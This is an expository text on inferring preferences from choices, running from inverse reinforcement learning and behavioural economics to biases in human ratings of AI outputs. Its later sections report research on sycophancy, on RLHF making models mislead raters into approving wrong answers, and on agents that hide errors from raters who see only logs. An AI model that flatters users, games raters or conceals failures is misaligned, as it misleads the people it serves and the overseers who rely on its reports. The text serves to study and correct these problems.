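The reward an observer infers also depends on which environment it watches. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features in different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first grid yields a reward that works in both. The possible routes in the second grid separate the features less well, so a reward learned there can fail in the first.

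An observer can use a deadline instead of a second discount rate to identify the reward. In the last month before the company scraps the bus, the manager has no reason to think about the future, so the observer can infer differences in immediate reward from the final decision and the rest from earlier decisions. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the reward stays the same throughout and the observer knows the value of the final state.

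If the reward can change every month, the ambiguity returns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) proposes choosing the reward that changes least often among those that fit the behaviour. Its algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. It provably finds the smallest number of changes. The data can't confirm the assumption that the demonstrator's reward really changed so rarely.

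These methods also require the observer to know the discount rates and what the demonstrator believes about the consequences of each action. Most researchers assume these beliefs are correct.

### Optimal and noisy demonstrators

A perfectly optimal manager would always keep a good engine and always replace a worn one, whether a month of good service earned 3 or 300. The policy would also be optimal if every reward were zero, because every action would then be equally good. The observer therefore learns only that no alternative is better than the chosen action.

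A noisy manager's choices reveal more about the rewards. If a month of good service earned 6 instead of 3, all the action values would double, and a Boltzmann-rational manager with β = 1 would replace worn engines 88% of the time instead of 73%. As with paired comparisons, the frequency of departures from the best option shows how much worse the alternatives are.

Too little noise is almost as uninformative as too much. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 and the observer knows β. Estimating this difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly the following number of choices.

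| β | Better action chosen | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 500 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

An optimal demonstrator can still reveal the sizes of rewards if the observer can vary the environment. Cao and colleagues cite work by Kareem Amin, Satinder Singh and others, who showed that optimal behaviour in suitably chosen environments identifies a reward that depends only on the state, except for the choice of zero and unit. Mosteller and Nogee did something similar when they varied the prize until their subjects were indifferent. With a noisy demonstrator, the observer doesn't need to vary the environment, but only if the observer has the right model of the noise.

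### A demonstrator who is still learning

Boltzmann rationality assumes the demonstrator knows the value of every action. Someone still finding out which films they like will make errors that depend on one another and change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

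They first assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall from always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by copying the learner's previous action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1. But the observer can't recover the rewards. For example, a person who watches a thriller every night has zero regret whether they love thrillers and dislike everything else or like all films equally.

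Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assume that the learner follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimated values that converge to the true ones. In this case the observer can treat the whole record as coming from a fixed policy and convert the choice frequencies into action values. The early mistakes are systematic, but their share of the record shrinks as it grows. If the error in the learner's estimates after t choices is 1/√t, for example, it averages 0.19 over the first 100 choices and 0.02 over the first 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the learner improves at about this rate, the observer's average error also falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of choices. The guarantee is weaker when some actions are rare, because their frequencies are harder to estimate.

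The method relies on the learner eventually learning every value correctly. A person who tries one bad thriller and avoids the genre from then on would violate this assumption, and a longer record would only make the observer more confident that the person dislikes thrillers. In problems with several states, the method recovers action values, so the observer still faces the ambiguity from potential shaping.

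### A demonstrator who is teaching

Some people deliberately depart from the most efficient behaviour because they know someone is watching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; work dating from 2016) compares people who do a task with people who try to show others what the task is.

Their model starts with an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and infers the reward by Bayes' rule. A teacher anticipates this inference. The probability that the teacher chooses a route is proportional to

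P(reward | route)^α,

where α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative routes. Suppose two routes lead to goal X, and someone who only wants to reach X takes each half the time. Someone heading for goal Y would start along the first route 30% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, the first route leaves the observer 62.5% sure that the goal is X, and the second 83% sure. A teacher with α = 1 takes the second route 57% of the time, and one with α = 10 takes it 95% of the time.

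In the first of two experiments, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. For each of the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing the goal to a partner took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 of 3 rounds, compared with 1.05 for people only trying to reach it. In the second experiment, each tile colour was either safe or lost people points, and those teaching took detours across the safe colours. They revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. A Boltzmann model described the teachers' behaviour worse than the teaching model did, even when Ho and colleagues set its noise very high, so the detours were not random errors.

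These departures from efficiency were systematic, but they made the inference more accurate. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which modelled people as just doing the task, recovered the rewards better from the teachers' routes than from the others'. However, Ho and colleagues had restricted the algorithm so that no coloured tile could have a positive reward. Without this restriction, it could have explained the loops by assigning positive rewards to the safe tiles.

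## Telling random error from systematic error in human choice

Random error averages out under the observer's model as choices accumulate, while systematic error pushes choices in a consistent direction and remains however many choices the observer collects. The same habit can therefore be a random error in one dataset and a systematic error in another.

Suppose a diner choosing between soup and salad takes whichever is nearest the till on 30% of days, and on the other days chooses deliberately, picking salad 60% of the time. If the soup is always nearest the till, the diner takes soup on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of days. Observing more lunches makes the estimate of this figure more precise, so an observer who goes by the majority becomes more confident that the diner prefers soup. If the canteen instead tosses a coin each morning to decide which dish goes nearest, the diner takes soup on 0.15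 + 0.28 = 43% of days, and the majority choice is salad, which the diner does prefer. An observer who records the layout could also model its effect, but would have to see both layouts to estimate it.

### The attraction effect

Random utility models allow a lot of noise, but they all imply regularity, which means that adding an option should never make people choose another option more often. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) looked for violations by giving 153 business students choices between products with two attributes, such as a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and another at $2.60 with a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer, a decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The decoy is clearly worse than the first beer, which has the same price and a higher rating, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more.

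Huber and colleagues predicted that a decoy would attract people to the option that clearly beats it, which they called the target. Few students chose the decoys, but the target's share was 9 percentage points higher on average in groups that saw a decoy, and higher in 18 of 24 cases. When 93 students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points. The researchers thought that many of these students had repeated their earlier answers.

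One explanation is that the decoy widens the range of quality. The third beer extends it from 50–70 to 40–70, so the second beer's lead of 20 points may look smaller. Decoys of this kind raised the target's share by 13 points, but those that widened the range further had no larger effect, so this is probably not the whole explanation. People may also save effort by settling for the easy comparison between the target and the decoy.

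The results for cars show how the same deviation can look like noise in one analysis and bias in another. Without a decoy, 44% of students chose car A over car B. A's share was 66% and 52% with the two decoys that favoured it, and 33% with each of the two that favoured B. An observer who pooled the four menus with decoys would find an average of 46%, close to the share without a decoy, and could treat the differences between menus as noise. But an observer with data only from the menu with the 66% share would conclude that most people prefer A, and collecting more choices from that menu would not correct this.

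Later studies found that the attraction effect depends heavily on how the options are presented. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found no such effect in 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. In one study, adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share of people who chose the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%. They also presented the same gambles in two ways. When people read the chances of winning as percentages, a decoy raised the share who chose a risky gamble from 14% to 28%. When people saw the chances as the shaded part of a wheel, the share hardly changed (24% and 26%).

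After reviewers had approved their plan, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 2,293 people in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. They varied the layout, the order of the options and whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, and found the effect in 23 of 24 conditions. It was weaker with graphs and when the competitor was between the target and the decoy. On average, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor.

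This ratio alone doesn't establish a violation of regularity, because a decoy could take choices from both options but more from the competitor. However, each option in a pair was equally likely to be the target, so under regularity the target could take at most half of all choices on average. Decoys took about 6% of choices in this experiment, so the target's share was about 57%, which no random utility model can explain.

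Outside the laboratory, the effect appears to be small. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. They compared pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better than the average of the other wines on sale, its share rose by roughly one percentage point. The effect was much weaker among people who bought wine often. Devine and colleagues had to infer what was on the shelves from what other customers bought that day. Shops may also stock wines to suit local tastes, so differences between their customers could explain part of the change.

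A violation of regularity shows that fixed utilities plus noise can't explain the choices, but it doesn't show which menu reveals what people value. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students may have assumed every product on the list was popular and taken the decoy as a sign that other people liked similar products. If so, the menu changed the students' beliefs about the options, and their choices may have been reasonable given those beliefs.

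### Noise that looks like a change of preference

Random error can also produce patterns that look systematic. Under expected utility theory, dividing all winning probabilities by four cuts the utility difference to a quarter, so noisy choices move closer to an even split. Someone with logistic noise who prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 by one unit of utility chooses it 73% of the time. When choosing between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, they choose the $3,000 option only 56% of the time, although their underlying preference is the same.

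Economists call this fall in the safer option's share the common ratio effect, and many have treated it as evidence against expected utility theory. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that the effect reveals little about preferences without strong assumptions about noise. A person has a common ratio preference only if dividing the probabilities changes how they value the options, not just how often they choose each one.

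McGranaghan and colleagues prove that the direction of the false effect depends on the sums an experimenter picks. If the safer option in the example had been worse by one unit, its share would have risen from 27% to 44%. Experimenters who mostly use questions where people favour the safe option will therefore tend to find a common ratio effect even if nobody has a common ratio preference.

A reversed majority counts against expected utility theory if one person with symmetric noise makes all the choices, but not if the choices come from a group. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe option by 4 units and 40% prefer the risky one by 10. About 59% of choices are then safe. After the division, the differences are 1 and 2.5 units, and the share of safe choices falls to

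0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 7.6% ≈ 47%.

The majority choice has switched to the risky option, although everyone maximises expected utility and nobody's preferences have changed. The people who prefer the risky option were so consistent at first that cutting the difference in expected utility to a quarter barely affects their choices, whereas the others now make many more errors.

McGranaghan and colleagues propose asking for valuations instead. The experimenter asks what certain sum would be as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what prize, with a 25% chance of winning, would be as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. If utility is the square root of money, an expected utility maximiser answers $2,560 both times. Someone with a common ratio preference gives a higher answer to the second question, because the prize is no longer certain, and so less appealing. If noise is symmetric around the true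 valuation, the average difference between an expected utility maximiser's two answers is still zero. In an online experiment with 900 people, they found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference.

This method also depends on an assumption about noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuation tests are biased under standard expected utility assumptions. The square-root example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the noise affects utility instead of the stated sum, so that people misjudge each comparison by 3 units of utility, up or down with equal probability. The average answer to the first question is then $2,569. In the second question, the prize has only a one-in-four chance of being paid, so its utility has to change by 12 units to make up for the same error, and the average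 answer rises to $2,704. An analyst would mistake this difference for a common ratio preference.

The bias in this example creates a false preference, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. To do that, it would have to work in the opposite direction and hide a real preference. Comparing median answers would remove the bias in the example if the noise in utility had a smooth symmetric distribution, but wouldn't help if the noise were lopsided. The type of question may matter too. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (Schneider and Shor, 2016) found that responses differed systematically depending on whether people chose between lotteries, priced them or rated how happy they would be with them.

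The 2024 result does not show that people maximise expected utility. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of probabilities and prizes and found regular patterns that fit neither expected utility theory nor its leading alternatives. Another approach uses response times. With these, the criterion of Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues can sometimes confirm the preference in each pair separately, even if one pair is much noisier than the other.

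### Consistent bias from noisy perception

Noise can also systematically bias people's decisions if they correct for it. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) models people who can read a sum of money perfectly well but have only an imprecise sense of how large it is. They combine this impression with prior expectations about which sums are likely, much as someone who thinks they see a three-metre-tall man in fog would guess that he is shorter.

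The model measures sums on a logarithmic scale, so that equal distances represent equal ratios. Impressions have a random error with standard deviation ν, and the sums that people expect have standard deviation σ. The best estimate lies between the impression and the typical sum, with a weight on the impression of

w = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

If one sum seems twice as large as another, the best estimate of their ratio is 2^w, which is less than 2. An even chance of the larger sum then seems worth less than the smaller sum for certain, so the person turns down the gamble.

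For a choice between a sure sum s and a prize r with probability p, the probability of taking the gamble is

Φ((log(r/s) − (1/w) × log(1/p)) / (√2 × ν)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Garcia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, points out that the model explains both random choice and apparent risk aversion by the same imprecision. The table shows its predictions when the sure sum is $10, the chance of winning is one half and σ is 0.6, which means that about two thirds of the sums people expect are within a factor of 1.8 of the typical one.

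| Perceptual noise ν | How often people take an even chance of $20 | Prize at which they take the gamble half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | $20.39 |
| 0.2 | 39% | $21.60 |
| 0.4 | 29% | $27.22 |

The bias in people's choices remains even when the errors in their impressions average out. As with Mosteller and Nogee's gambles, an analyst could attribute this bias to a curved utility function, although utility is proportional to money in the model. The bias is also hard to call a mistake, because people with imprecise impressions earn more on average, across the sums they expect to encounter, by using this rule than by taking every impression at face value.

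The two accounts make different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose ν is 0.2 and an experimenter halves σ by offering a narrower range of sums for long enough that people's expectations adjust. The model predicts that they will take the even chance of $20 only 14% of the time, down from 39%, because they trust their impressions less. If their attitude to risk were fixed, this rate would not change. In the model, the premium people demand depends on the ratio of the prize to the sure sum, not on the size of the stakes, which can explain why people are cautious even about a few dollars.

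A related model extends this idea from sums of money to probabilities. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how sure they were that their decision was best for them. People who were less sure responded too weakly to differences in probability, so their average behaviour moved towards an intermediate option. For example, someone who gives 80% weight to the stated probability and 20% to a default of one half treats a 10% chance as 18% and a 90% chance as 82%. They would seem to like risk when the chance of winning is small and dislike it when the chance is large, even if they valued money in proportion to the amount.

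Enke and Graeber found the same pattern when they made people less sure by making the problem more complex. This supports the explanation based on uncertainty, since there is no obvious reason for a stable taste for risk to change with the difficulty of the arithmetic. They found similar results for beliefs and economic forecasts. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) describe how the model applies when people receive new evidence. Those who find Bayes' rule hard to apply rely more on a mental default and adjust their beliefs less than they should.

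Making the question easier, for example by showing the lottery's average payout, may reduce this kind of bias. If people's choices then change, some of what looked like a preference was probably uncertainty about the best answer. However, showing an average could also persuade people that they ought to maximise it.

### Choices that depend on the frame

A frame is a feature of the choice situation that changes what people choose without changing the options, such as which pension plan is the default or which of two AI answers a rater sees first. If an observer can't tell which frame reveals people's real preferences, one cautious response is to rely only on choices that no frame reverses.

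In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule for judging whether people are better off. Roughly, the rule ranks x above y if people never choose y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle. They also show that no other welfare criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what people chose. If a worker joins a pension plan whether or not enrolment is automatic, the rule ranks joining above not joining for that worker. If the worker always accepts the default, the rule ranks neither option above the other.

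The rule handles frames better than random error, because a single mistaken choice can remove a ranking. In the part of Huber and colleagues' experiment that students repeated, they chose a decoy in about 2% of choices from three options, even though one of the other options was clearly better. Applied strictly, the rule would not rank the better product above the decoy for the students who chose the decoy. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, such as ignoring mistaken choices, but the observer then needs evidence beyond the choices themselves to identify the mistakes.

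Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, ask what an observer can learn about preferences when framing affects only some people's choices. Suppose 50% of workers join a pension plan when they have to sign up, and 90% of a separate but otherwise similar group join when enrolment is automatic. If automatic enrolment never makes anyone less likely to join, then 50% would join under either default, 10% would stay out under either, and 40% would follow the default.

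The observer must also assume that people who choose the same way under both defaults are choosing what they prefer. The share of these consistent workers who prefer to join is then 50/60, or about 83%. If automatic enrolment might lead some people to opt out who would otherwise have joined, the observer can conclude only that the share is at least about 83%. This is partial identification, in which the data narrow the answer to a range.

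Between 50% and 90% of the whole workforce prefer to join, depending on what the 40% who follow the default would prefer. If that 40% have the same preferences as everyone else, the share is 83%, but they may differ in ways that also affect how much they need a pension. Goldin and Reck show that recovering the whole population's preferences requires understanding how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame, which here is the default.

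One way to study this is to compare groups. Suppose half the workers are older and half are younger, with these enrolment rates:

| Workers | Must sign up | Automatic enrolment | Choose consistently | Consistent workers who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 72% | 92% | 80% | 90% |
| Younger | 28% | 88% | 40% | 70% |
| All | 50% | 90% | 60% | 83% |

Goldin and Reck illustrate their methods with data on automatic enrolment in pension plans. Among workers who choose consistently, 83% prefer to join. Younger workers are more likely to follow the default, so this figure gives older workers too much weight. The younger workers who do choose consistently are also less likely to want the pension. If workers who follow the default have the same preferences as consistent workers of their own age, 80% of the whole workforce prefer to join.

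The estimate of 80% still depends on the untested assumption that, within each age group, workers who follow the default want the pension as often as those who choose consistently. Young workers who ignore the pension form may be the ones with debts to repay, who would be better off saving less. Varying the strength of the frame could provide some evidence. If a reminder led more of them to choose the same way under both defaults, the observer could check whether these newly consistent workers wanted the pension as often as the others. The observer still wouldn't know the preferences of workers who followed the default despite every reminder, and some of them may have no settled preference.

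## Systematic error in human ratings of AI outputs

The people who compare answers for reward models often work quickly and without a way to check facts. If the same features of an answer mislead most of them, the error is systematic, and a reward model fitted to their ratings gives high scores to answers with those features.

### Agreement between annotators

Developers often check the quality of ratings by asking several people to rate the same answers. Two people who guess will sometimes agree, so statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 correct for agreement by chance. Both equal 1 when raters always agree.

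Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Agreement between crowdworkers, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. When one of two texts answered a different request, the crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time, which shows that they were paying attention.

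Neither result shows that the ratings were accurate. Suppose 30 of 100 answers contain a factual error. One group of raters all miss the same 20 errors, because those answers sound authoritative, and judge everything else correctly. Their AC1 is 1, but every one of them is wrong about 20 answers, and so is any majority of them. In another group, each rater makes independent mistakes on 10% of answers. Two of these raters agree only 82% of the time, which gives an AC1 of about 0.67, but a majority of five is right about 99% of the time. The jury theorem applies only to the group that agrees less. (Agreement can also be low because raters honestly want different things.)

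Crowdworkers also made a consistent error when rating the mismatched texts. Hosking and colleagues had told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in texts that answered a different request. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of specific faults.

### Confident tone

In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without telling the raters. They collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs, and themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers' checks found fewer.

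Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. This could be partly because better answers are more assertive, but that explanation fits the comparison with the researchers' labels less easily. Those labels are not fully independent evidence, because the people who made them had also proposed the hypothesis.

Factual errors also influenced overall quality scores much less than refusals did. A reward model fitted to such scores would therefore penalise a false answer less than an unhelpful one, even if raters noticed every error.

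### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human ratings encourage it, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a logistic regression estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

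Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. For each prompt, five crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and an answer that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts and could not use the internet, so the result reflects their ability to recognise the truth more than any wish for flattery. The reward model for Claude 2, an assistant released in 2023, scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

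Newer evidence suggests the bias is smaller and less uniform. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right, so they also assessed whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They used a language model to grade answers in three datasets, after checking that its judgements matched human ones in about 92% of test cases.

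| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but there were exceptions. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had sampled, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. A general liking for agreement therefore cannot explain the results in all three datasets. The results also depend on where the ratings come from and what the raters think they are judging.

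### Length

The bias towards long answers can be small in human ratings. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. However, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models trained to predict human judgements favour longer answers. In one earlier case, training on a reward model fitted to Stack Exchange votes produced long answers of lower quality. A difference that hardly matters in any one comparison can become important when training consistently pushes in the same direction.

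### How training amplifies a shared error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose a user states a false belief, 20% of a model's answers agree with it before training, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time. With unlimited ratings, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores agreeing answers higher than corrections by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

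Training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(kr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and k measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. The odds of an agreeing answer rise by a factor of 1.5^k.

| Strength of training, k | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
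| 10 | 94% |

The reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly, but its scores include the raters' shared error as if it were value. Training on those scores therefore favors answers that the raters overrate.

Raters can prefer agreeing answers to corrections in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours corrections on average. Suppose nine tenths of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other tenth are dangerous and win only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so very weak training reduces agreement. Stronger training increases agreement, to 25% at training strength k = 1, because it removes the dangerous answers and keeps the persuasive ones.

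Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's error above a correction. They took questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and for each they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, where corrections scored higher on average.

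Human ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further if a professor had made it. Those models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, whereas every version with further training gave in more often, including versions that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the largest current systems.

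### Approval of wrong answers

Training on ratings may also make errors harder for people to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge answers about long texts, and ten students ten minutes to judge computer programs. They compared the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. The table gives the results for the programming task and for two reward models on the reading task, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena.

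| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. Raters put in no less effort after the models were trained, but between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that raters wrote.

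Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training behind these results. The code cut the reading texts so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the texts, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

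They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so they have not shown that raters would have judged the corrected model's answers accurately. The original raters did approve more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF because finding the right answer earned the model little extra reward. It does show how training can favour persuasion when the reward model cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

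### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

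The tests before release did not reveal the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

Users liked answers that were bad for them, so a larger trial of the same kind would not have helped. In OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

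The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. Ratings from users who want to enjoy a conversation may also have different biases from those of paid annotators.

### Raters who see only part of the work

AI systems increasingly do work that raters don't fully see, such as running commands on a computer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees a record of the work, forms beliefs about what happened and chooses by applying the logistic rule to the expected reward.

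Suppose an AI agent is asked to install some software. The rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error message at −3, and a failure with a hidden error message at −6, because nobody will know to fix it. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, they value the empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, and so prefer it to the visible failure. A standard reward model then gives hidden failures a reward of −0.6, and the agent learns to hide its errors. The incentive disappears only if the rater thinks the chance of hiding is above 50%.

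Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent scores better by making the rater overestimate its work. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by filling the log with details that the rater would rather not read. They prove that if the same events always produce the same record, any suboptimal policy that results from training on the ratings must show at least one of these faults.

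An observer who knows the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct the inference. If other logs openly record a skipped installation, the observer can use comparisons with them to establish that its value is 0. The value x of a hidden failure then follows from 0.1x + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6, which gives x = −6. An observer who wrongly put the rater's belief at 12% instead of 10% would get −5. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred total rewards, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would be enough to recover those rewards.

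Even if the rater's beliefs are known exactly, comparisons may not be enough to recover the rewards. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the rater considers both equally likely. The rater's comparisons then depend only on the average value of the two cases. If the average is 5, both values could be 5, or they could be 105 with suppression and −95 without. An agent trained on the latter values would always suppress messages. In general, comparisons identify total rewards up to a constant only if any change to those totals, other than adding a constant to all of them, would alter at least one of the rater's expectations.

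In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons did not determine the rewards. The simulated rater's beliefs were also known exactly, whereas real raters differ in what they believe, and few have beliefs about everything that might have happened on a computer.

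### Better raters, instructions and assistance

Expertise helps if raters also have the time and information to use it. Wen and colleagues' programming raters knew Python and could run the code, but their error rate still rose from 31% to 46% after the model was trained with RLHF. For the reading task, the correct answers came from several people who worked without a time limit. Chandna and colleagues' result suggests that access to the evidence matters a lot, though the study changed other things too.

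Instructions can change what raters reward. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) recommends giving raters clear guidelines and asking them to explain their rankings. The much weaker preference for agreement in Community Alignment is encouraging, but its instructions may not be the cause, because the dataset also differed in its raters, prompts and answers. Hosking and colleagues gave crowdworkers explicit instructions about factual accuracy, but the crowdworkers still confused accuracy with general quality.

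AI systems can assist raters by breaking up tasks, writing tests or criticising answers. Wen and colleagues warned that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Replacing the raters with an AI judge can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values such as empathy and social harmony because they might lead a judge to reward sycophancy. A small model trained with instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played them down.

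Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to training that stops it from increasing sycophancy. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the example with 60% of choices favouring agreement, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the share of agreeing answers at 20% but not reduce it. The method needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes.

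### Removing a bias that not all raters share

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to separate the features of an answer that people value from spurious ones before fitting the reward model. If developers can measure a proxy for the bias, such as length, the method keeps only the underlying features that are statistically independent of it. They prove that this separation is possible if changes in the proxy affect the spurious features strongly enough. If the proxy is length, however, the method also discards valuable features that vary with length, such as thoroughness.

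They tested this version by adding "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in the training data, then changing how often the phrase appeared with correct answers in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model chose the correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 47% for a standard one. The bias was artificial and the developers knew what it was, which makes it much easier to remove than one nobody has noticed.

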